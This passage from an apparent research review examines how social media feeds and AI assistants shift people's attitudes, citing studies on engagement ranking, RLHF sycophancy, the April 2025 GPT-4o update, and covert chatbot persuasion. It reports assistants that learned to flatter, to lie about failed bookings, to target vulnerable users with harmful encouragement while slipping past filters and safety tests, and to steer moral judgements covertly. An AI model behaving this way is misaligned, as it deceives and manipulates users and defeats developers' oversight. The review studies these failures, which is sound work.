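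The shift after several months in Stray and colleagues' experiment was slightly smaller than the shift after one week in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment. If each week of a changed feed added to the effect of the last, it should have been much larger. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments used different methods and measures, and Stray and colleagues could change feeds only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. Stray and colleagues argue that six months was probably long enough for the effects to level off. The final survey took place while the extension was still running, so this experiment doesn't show what happens after the intervention stops either.

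These interventions raise the same question about legitimacy as any other, even though many people would welcome less hostility. In the ten-day experiment, 74 per cent of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. That reassured the researchers, because people who don't notice a change are less likely to give the answers they think the researchers want. But it also gave most participants no reason to stop or redirect what was happening to their opinions. They had at least agreed to take part in a study and could uninstall the extension, an option users wouldn't have if a platform made the same change for everyone. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that designing algorithms to shift attitudes raises serious ethical and political questions.

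### Short sessions on a copy of YouTube

Some critics worry that video recommendations draw people towards extreme views. Liu, Hu and colleagues tested this on a website they built to look like YouTube (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025). Their four experiments included 8,883 people and covered gun control and the minimum wage.

In three of the experiments, participants watched a video and then repeatedly chose the next one from four recommendations. Some people got recommendations that mostly shared the slant of the video they had just watched, while others got an equal mix from both sides. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea by assigning people to a series of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became steadily more extreme.

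The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they spent on the site, but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. The choice of first video did affect the attitudes of people with moderate views, which suggests that the surveys could detect persuasion.

Each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes. Liu and colleagues say that they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on a small number of vulnerable people. Their results count against the claim that a few slanted recommendations radicalise large numbers of viewers. They provide little evidence about changes in values, which half an hour of videos would be unlikely to cause under almost any theory.

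Experiments with automated accounts suggest that viewers can redirect YouTube's recommendations fairly easily. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi and Watts, 2024) used bots that copied real people's viewing to separate the algorithm's influence from the users' own intentions. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of the findings, a history of watching extremist videos soon stops affecting the recommendations if the viewer switches to moderate ones. On X, by contrast, a followed account stays in the chronological feed until the user unfollows it. Because bots have no opinions, these tests don't show whether a viewer's opinions would change back along with the recommendations.

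### What people click on and what they say they want

A feed that maximises engagement may show people things they would rather not see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that the platform's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read all of these tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it.

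The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents than the newest tweets did, and reading them made people feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices very slightly better than the newest tweets. But they liked the political tweets it chose less than the newest political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations, even though Twitter's tests had shown that the algorithm kept people on the platform for longer.

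Milli and colleagues recorded people's reactions just after they read each tweet, and those reactions may have faded within the hour. Participants' answers about what they wanted to see are preferences about tweets, and one can only guess at the values behind them.

Those answers are a small piece of evidence against the strongest fear about feeds, that years of engagement ranking have remade people's tastes to match what they are shown. If that had happened, users should have wanted the angry political tweets in the engagement-ranked feed, but on average they still preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed. The ranking may have shifted their preferences partway, which the study could not have detected because it surveyed each person only once. Milli and colleagues also note that an algorithm influences whom people follow over time, so even the chronological feed was partly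 a product of earlier ranking. Gauthier and colleagues later observed this effect on follows directly.

Milli and colleagues simulated one possible remedy, a feed that ranks posts by what people say they want. They kept the ten tweets each person liked best out of the roughly 20 that person had rated. These feeds were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feeds.

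The simulation may exaggerate the problem because it had so few tweets to choose from. People might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents if there had been more of them. Still, the simulation shows how two parts of Ammann's concern can conflict. Ranking by stated wishes would give people more say over what influences them, but they might use it to avoid the arguments most likely to make them reconsider.

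## Assistants trained on users' approval, 2022 to 2026

Feeds learn mostly from clicks and viewing time, but developers train assistants largely on people's stated judgements of the assistants' answers. This partly avoids the clickbait problem, since a disappointed reader can mark an answer down. But people judge an answer after reading it, and by then it may have changed what they believe, how they feel or what they want.

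### How ratings shape an assistant

Developers start with a base model, which has learned to predict text, and train it on examples of good answers. Most then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which became widely known in 2022 when OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a paid rater says which is better.
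2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score.
3. The assistant answers many new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the second step, the gap between two scores gives the probability that a rater would prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

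In the third, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that does best on

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ is the assistant's answer and $r$ is the reward model's score. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the assistant has moved from $\pi_0$, the model as it was before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that distance. Without the penalty, training can produce odd answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

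Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan, and the assistant can give only a flattering answer or a frank one. Raters prefer the flattering answer 70 per cent of the time, so the reward model scores it about 0.85 higher. Before training, the assistant flatters 10 per cent of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.25, the best policy multiplies the odds of flattery by about 30, which raises the rate to 77 per cent. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the rate rises to only 38 per cent. A moderate preference among raters can thus produce a strong or mild habit of flattery in the assistant, depending on $\beta$, a setting unrelated to flattery.

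Neither formula takes any account of why the raters preferred an answer. It may have helped them, but it may also have persuaded them of something false, put them in a good mood or hidden a mistake. Carroll's point that short-sighted recommenders have little incentive to change their users is weaker here, because an answer can change the reader and collect the reward within a single step. (Carroll and colleagues add that a reward model trained once and never updated may instead hold people to what they wanted at the time.)

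The best-known result of training assistants on users' approval is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on it. In a 2023 study of five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, Mrinank Sharma and co-authors found that answers matching the user's stated view often got higher preference ratings, and that optimising for those ratings could make answers less truthful. Ratings aren't the only possible cause. In 2026 Lujain Ibrahim and two co-authors trained five models to sound warmer, and their error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models also affirmed more false beliefs, particularly when the user sounded sad.

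### Simulated users and the vulnerable 2 per cent

Paid raters usually reveal little about themselves to the assistant, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average. Ordinary users reveal a good deal about themselves before they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and their ratings cost the developer nothing. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what an assistant might learn from these users' feedback.

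The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the assistant's responses. The researchers trained the assistant to produce more of what earned a thumbs-up and less of what earned a thumbs-down, then repeated the process with the updated model. They did this in four settings.

| Setting | What the simulated users tended to reward | What the assistant learned |
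|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | To encourage the wish, even with practical tips |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky step, such as trying smoking | Conversations in which they took the step and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers, so that more users took it |
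| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared after a few rounds of training, in conversations of only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant over as many as ten steps, which in theory should make manipulation more likely. The training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than the short version. They expect longer horizons to increase harm once training methods improve.

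In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rather hear a hard truth. So the researchers gave some therapy users a background that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and had only those users reward harmful encouragement. The rest were independent-minded and rewarded sound advice. Even when just 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to recognise them from what they had revealed and to encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

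Arithmetic explains the result. If 98 of 100 users each give a point for sound advice and the other two each give a point for harmful encouragement, an assistant that gives everyone sound advice earns 98 points, and one that gives everyone encouragement earns 2. Only an assistant that tells the two groups apart and gives each what it likes can earn all 100. The researchers got the same result when they did not tell the assistant that the vulnerable users were gullible, so it could identify them from other cues.

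They then tried two remedies. First, they mixed standard safety examples into the training, up to three-quarters of the data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the assistant's scores on public safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Second, they used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before the assistant learned from them. Filtering often helped, though none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings. The assistant instead learned to discourage the trip in ways the filter didn't catch, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in that weather. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the blatant cases, but the assistant learned to behave badly from the borderline ones that remained.

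When the researchers had one of the trained assistants write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is poor evidence that the assistant planned to manipulate the user. Still, the result suggests that such reasoning could reassure a developer who reads it.

The experiment involved no real users, and it shows what an assistant can learn when researchers deliberately choose bad rewards. It does not show a change in anyone's values, even those of a simulated user, because the therapy users already wanted the drugs when the conversation began. Williams and colleagues reply that their result requires only a small minority of real users to rate answers this way, which is easy to believe. They also cite a 2024 study in which Jiaxin Wen and co-authors found that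 training on human feedback can lead models to mislead real raters about factual and coding questions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. According to VentureBeat (2025), ChatGPT began to praise almost any idea a user proposed, however impractical or harmful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

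OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had the best access, but its explanation is an informed guess, because it did not report testing it by retraining the model without the new signal.

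OpenAI put the update through its usual tests before releasing it. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used in the launch decision measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to a trial in which a small group of users liked the update. That trial was a weak check because it measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings, which the new signal had trained the model to earn, so an assistant that had learned to win people over would have passed more easily than an honest one.

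OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen a problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its review process, promised that behaviour problems could block a launch even when users like the model, and planned a trial phase for volunteers.

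In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could well reduce empty praise, which people tire of. But Alice's developers also trained her assistant for long-term satisfaction, and it merely soothed her worries. Such training discourages flattery that people come to regret, but it still rewards any that they never recognize.

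The company said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. It published nothing on how the few days of flattery affected them, so the episode is evidence about training and testing but not about users' values.

### Flattering advice after a quarrel

Experiments with people show that sycophantic advice affects their judgement. The first part of *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 11 models with those of people. On average, the models affirmed what the user had done 49 per cent more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided that the poster had behaved badly, the models took the poster's side 51 per cent of the time.

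The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel in which the forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it in eight exchanges with a live chatbot, which the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not. All participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologising. The table shows the difference in average ratings between people who got sycophantic advice and people who got critical advice.

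| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, reply in a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These effects are large for a single exchange or conversation, but smaller when the quarrel is real. In the live chat, sycophantic advice raised people's belief that they were right by about 25 per cent and lowered their willingness to make amends by about 10 per cent. Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. In an exploratory analysis of these messages, 75 per cent of those given critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those given sycophantic advice.

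A warm tone made no significant difference to these results. People trusted advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but it did not influence them significantly less. They also rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent better and were about 13 per cent more willing to return to the sycophantic assistant. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to remove the sycophancy.

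The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval when the researchers tried them. The figures therefore combine the effects of flattery and criticism, and they don't show how someone would have felt after thinking the quarrel over alone. Participants also answered straight away, so the effect might have faded by the next morning.

These experiments changed people's judgement of a particular quarrel. Someone who becomes surer that they were right, or less willing to apologise, may care as much as ever about fairness and about their friend. Another exploratory finding fits this reading, because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. People who aren't reminded of the other side may simply give it less weight that day.

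Values would take longer to change. A man who took every quarrel to a flattering assistant for a year might stop asking how his wife or colleagues saw things, and eventually care less about their views. Researchers could test this by giving people either a flattering or a frank assistant for several months, then asking them to judge disputes they had never discussed with it.

Flattery may matter more for the value changes it prevents than for those it causes. Feeling guilty after a quarrel can lead people to realize that they have been treating others badly, and some then come to care more about others. An assistant that talks them out of the guilt would block this legitimate change, as Charlie's therapy chatbot might. People may also not notice the flattery. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and people who think they have heard a fair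 opinion have little reason to seek another.

### Training on written principles

Developers have reasons to limit flattery, and some now train against it directly. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes one attempt. Anthropic used automated graders to check for sycophancy in about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of them, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. The rate was 18 per cent when users pushed back against Claude, compared with 9 per cent when they did not.

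Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations about relationships in which the user pushed back in similar ways. The model being trained wrote two answers to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. Training on users' approval rewards the assistant for pleasing the user. This method removes that flaw because the grader isn't a party to the quarrel, but Williams and colleagues expect models to learn to exploit AI graders too.

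To test the result, Anthropic took real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic and had new models continue them as if the earlier replies were their own. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it was also less sycophantic on other subjects. Much else had changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training data caused the drop.

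Sycophancy has continued to fall in later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that the new model was less sycophantic overall than its predecessors. In the test, one AI model probed the new model in about 4,100 simulated sessions and another scored its behaviour. Wu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, scored 1.60 for sycophancy on Anthropic's scale of 1 to 10, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5.

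The September model did worse than Mythos 5 on what Anthropic calls "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. In June, Anthropic had reported a similar tradeoff for Claude Sonnet 5, which was much less sycophantic than its predecessor but gave slightly more of these replies. The tradeoff matters for value change because an assistant that lectures people might influence what they care about at least as much as one that agrees with them, yet replacing agreement with lectures would improve its score on a sycophancy test.

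One company made these measurements on its own models, mostly using its own models as judges. Wu and colleagues reviewed eight developers' models up to October 2026 and found few comparable figures for the newest ones. Rankings also depend on the test. Kim and co-authors tested ten models with simulated patients who pressed them increasingly hard to change their medical advice, and the models ranked differently than they had on an earlier sycophancy test.

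An average over thousands of sessions could also miss an assistant that misbehaves with only a few people. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity on the assistant that had learned to target 2 per cent of its users, and it scored no differently from the original model. Anthropic accepts that no feasible number of test sessions could characterise very rare behaviours. Examining the model's answers to the kinds of users in its training conversations is more promising, because any targeting should be visible there, but only the developer has those conversations.

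## Experiments with chatbots and writing aids, 2023 to 2026

An assistant can influence people without flattering them, even when they haven't asked for its opinion. For example, someone who uses autocomplete to save typing may not notice that the suggestions favor one view.

### Writing aids with a built-in slant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest, split into two groups, used a writing aid built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which suggested a continuation whenever they paused. Without telling participants, the researchers had instructed the model to argue for social media in one group and against it in the other.

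People with a writing aid were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the side the aid favoured. Convenience explained some of this, since people who rushed leaned furthest towards the aid's side. But on average, people wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any of the aid's text, and those who spent four to six minutes on the task still leaned towards its side. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of the people whose aid favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. On the full scale of answers, aids favouring either side moved opinion by about 0.2 standard deviations.

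Few people noticed the slant. Only 10 per cent of those who already agreed with the view that the suggestions favoured thought they were unbalanced, as did only 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with 2,582 people, on topics including the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons. *Science Advances* published the work in March 2026. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that attitudes shifted by roughly half a point on a five-point scale, and that the shift occurred even among people who did not accept the suggested text.

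That last detail complicates one popular explanation, that people come to believe what they find themselves writing. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the slanted suggestions influenced people more than the same kind of arguments written out in advance, which counts against another explanation, that the suggestions work by supplying good arguments. Jakesch and colleagues had raised a third possibility, that a suggestion interrupts people while they are working out what they think and makes them spend time on the model's view.

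Warnings about the bias, given before or after the writing task, did not prevent the shift. This matches what Carrella and colleagues found with pop-up warnings on political advertisements. Labels don't seem to help much either. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment on more than 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy were just as persuasive when labelled as AI-generated. Teaching people about AI may work better than warning them, since *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief lesson gave some protection.

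Slanted writing aids look worse by Ammann's test than most of the feeds discussed earlier. Most users were unaware of the influence, and those who were warned shifted their attitudes anyway, so knowing about the slant did little to help them correct for it. However, the researchers measured attitudes rather than values, and only soon after the task.

### Moral advice and moral judgement

Experiments on moral advice come closer to testing effects on people's values. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it. The researchers showed one of these answers to each of 767 Americans, who then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one version, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the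 other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a stranger off a bridge.

People's judgements tended to follow the advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. In the bridge case, the advice changed which answer the majority gave. Yet 80 per cent of participants said they would have made the same judgement without it.

Yue Teng and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong used live conversations instead, and checked two weeks later whether the effects had lasted. Their study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, began with 53 people (average age 23). Each read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler. They rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved on a similar scale. After rating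 an act, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again.

For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to change the person's rating without saying so. If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot pushed for leniency, for instance by mentioning the pressure the wrongdoer was under. If it was below 5, the chatbot pushed for strictness, for instance by pointing out harms the person had overlooked. If it was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. For the other four acts, a different chatbot talked about something neutral, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

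| Average rating | Participants | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immorality, pushed towards strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Immorality, pushed towards leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Immorality, neutral chat | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| Punishment, pushed towards strictness | 26 | 3.23 | 3.94 | 4.25 |
| Punishment, pushed towards leniency | 26 | 6.52 | 6.35 | 6.23 |
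| Punishment, neutral chat | 26 | 4.46 | 4.49 | 4.40 |

Immorality ratings moved in the direction the chatbot pushed, by more than a point towards strictness and half a point towards leniency, and both changes were still present after two weeks. The effect on punishment was weak, and the only significant change was a rise two weeks after a push towards strictness. Teng and colleagues suggest the effect was weak because they had instructed the chatbot to target immorality and because people treat punishment as a separate question.

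### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

Teng and colleagues let each person's first rating decide which way the chatbot pushed, so its effect could be mistaken for regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low ratings to be followed by more typical ones. Suppose a participant usually thinks the manager's favouritism deserves about a 6, but she is in a bad mood and gives it an 8. The chatbot then pushes her towards leniency. Her next rating will probably be nearer 6, whatever the chatbot told her. Similarly, someone who first gives an unusually low rating will tend to drift upwards, which is also the direction in which the chatbot pushed.

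The neutral chats do not fully control for the drift of ratings towards the middle. High first ratings drift down and low ones drift up, so the drifts can cancel out in the average and make the control group look stable. The study's main index of persuasion has the same flaw. It counts a drift from 8 to 7 as a success of 12.5 per cent after a push towards leniency, but as minus 12.5 per cent after a neutral chat.

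Teng and colleagues address this in a supplement by splitting the neutral-chat ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Neither group changed significantly over the five minutes, but the ratings the chatbot targeted did. This is good evidence that the conversations had an immediate effect, although the result for leniency only just reached statistical significance.

The evidence for a lasting effect is much weaker. Over the following two weeks, the high ratings in the neutral condition fell significantly, as regression to the mean would predict, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. The gap between the two groups therefore narrowed, so some of the drop that remained after two weeks would have happened without the chatbot. Measuring how much would require comparing the change from the first rating to the last in both groups, with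 similar starting points. Teng and colleagues take the results as proof that the persuasion persisted, but they do not report that comparison. Their claim that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks also doesn't follow from the comparisons they do report.

Another problem is that the chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale and never tried to make a harsh judge harsher. Thinking carefully about both sides of a case for five minutes might also moderate extreme ratings, and the people who chatted about cats had no such opportunity. The researchers could have ruled out both explanations by choosing the direction of every push at random and adding a chatbot that discussed each case even-handedly.

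Even a lasting change in these ratings may not be a change in values, because the chatbot was told to bring up motives and consequences, which could have changed what participants believed about the case. The study's own data could help test this, since three of the eight acts involve favouritism: the manager promotes a relative, a judge takes a friend's case, and a player passes only to his close friends. Someone who came to care less about impartiality after discussing the manager should also have become more lenient towards the judge and the player, even if they had only talked about pets after reading those two cases. Teng and colleagues report only averages for the acts that people did not discuss. Those averages barely moved, but they combine people whom the chatbot had pushed in opposite directions, so any shifts could have cancelled out.

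The study is more convincing as an example of a covert process. Teng and colleagues instructed the chatbot never to reveal which way it was steering participants. Participants found it about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one, and the researchers infer from this that nobody noticed the influence. This is a rough test, because a person can notice that a chatbot is arguing for leniency and still like it.

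### Open argument and human experts

In most experiments on AI persuasion, the chatbot argues openly for a position. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* describes one from the 2024 American presidential campaign, in which voters talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured one candidate. Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris after talking to a pro-Harris chatbot, and Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump after talking to a pro-Trump one. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

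The evidence is less clear on whether chatbots can also make people surer of what they already think. In the American experiment, voters who talked to a chatbot that supported their candidate became more attached to that candidate. But *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations about issues such as housing and immigration reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, and found no sign that chatbots could increase it.

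*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding comparison with human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how much each kind of persuader shifted their ratings, compared with a non-political chat.

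| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of them another eight hours with a coaching tool, which showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. They still trailed the AI by about four points. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

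In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. This was a change in behaviour, which may work differently from a change in attitude. Hackenburg and colleagues write that earlier work, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), showed that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated.

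Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on participants had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. A single conversation therefore seems to have a small lasting effect on what people think about one policy. Nobody has yet tested whether many conversations would have a larger one.

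### Eight weeks of covert argument

People rarely use a chatbot to have their minds changed about a policy. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tried to reproduce more ordinary conditions. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups and gave them a chatbot to use for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group had an unmodified chatbot. The third had an unmodified chatbot and then a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

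Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. Karthik Tadepalli makes a similar argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). He accepts that the best models are more persuasive than the best humans in experiments but finds no evidence of comparable effects outside them.

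The stronger influence was also the more visible one, which matters for legitimacy. A person who knows that a chatbot is trying to persuade them can argue back, check what it tells them or end the conversation, which is most of what Ammann's test requires. Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, makes a similar distinction in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026). He argues that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation gets around this by deceiving them. By either standard, a large change of opinion after an open debate is harder to call illegitimate than a small one that nobody noticed.

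The covert chatbot's 1-point shift does not show that secrecy weakens influence, because the chatbot could argue only when its user raised the subject, and many people may go eight weeks without mentioning a particular economic policy. If the policy came up once or twice, the shift reflects very little argument. The slanted writing aids were also covert, yet they moved opinion by about 0.2 standard deviations in a few minutes, probably because everyone who used them had to write about the topic. How often a subject comes up, and how hard a person is thinking about it at the time, may matter more than whether the influence is hidden.

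Small covert effects could still add up across many users, as Benn and Lazar argued about automated influence in general. A one-percentage-point shift among 100 million users would be a net change of about a million people.

Even when persuasion is open, people may not know whether a machine is doing it. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. *How Far Did They Go?* examines a more troubling case, in which unidentified researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The researchers halted the experiment after an ethical backlash.

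Telling people they are talking to a machine might not protect them. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants debated everyday questions, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. An AI system wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, though they were free to resist, as Ammann's test requires. Many people regard an AI's position as fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it.

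People may also object to persuasion they can see. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that Americans and Britons considered political outreach less acceptable, and more threatening to their freedom, when its purpose was to persuade.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The AI's main advantage over the debaters seems to have been the amount of information it could supply. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the human and AI conditions, the number of checkable claims explained 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness. However, the restriction changed speed, length and the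 number of claims together, and the researchers say they can't tell why making more claims persuades people.

*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, separates some of these factors. The AI was far less effective when the researchers told it to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. When they dropped the instruction to persuade and let it supply relevant facts, belief in the conspiracy still fell by 11.6 points, about as much as with the standard instructions. Halving the length of its replies made no detectable difference. This does not necessarily conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' results, because shortening the replies cut the number of claims by only a third, from about 26 to 18, whereas the limits on the AI in the debating experiment cut it by two-thirds.

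Conversation may also make AI more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier and larger study led by Hackenburg, talking with an AI was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a message it had written, a gain of three or four points. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the conversations' effect remained. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found little benefit from interaction over a single generic message, though a smaller experiment could easily miss a gain of that size.

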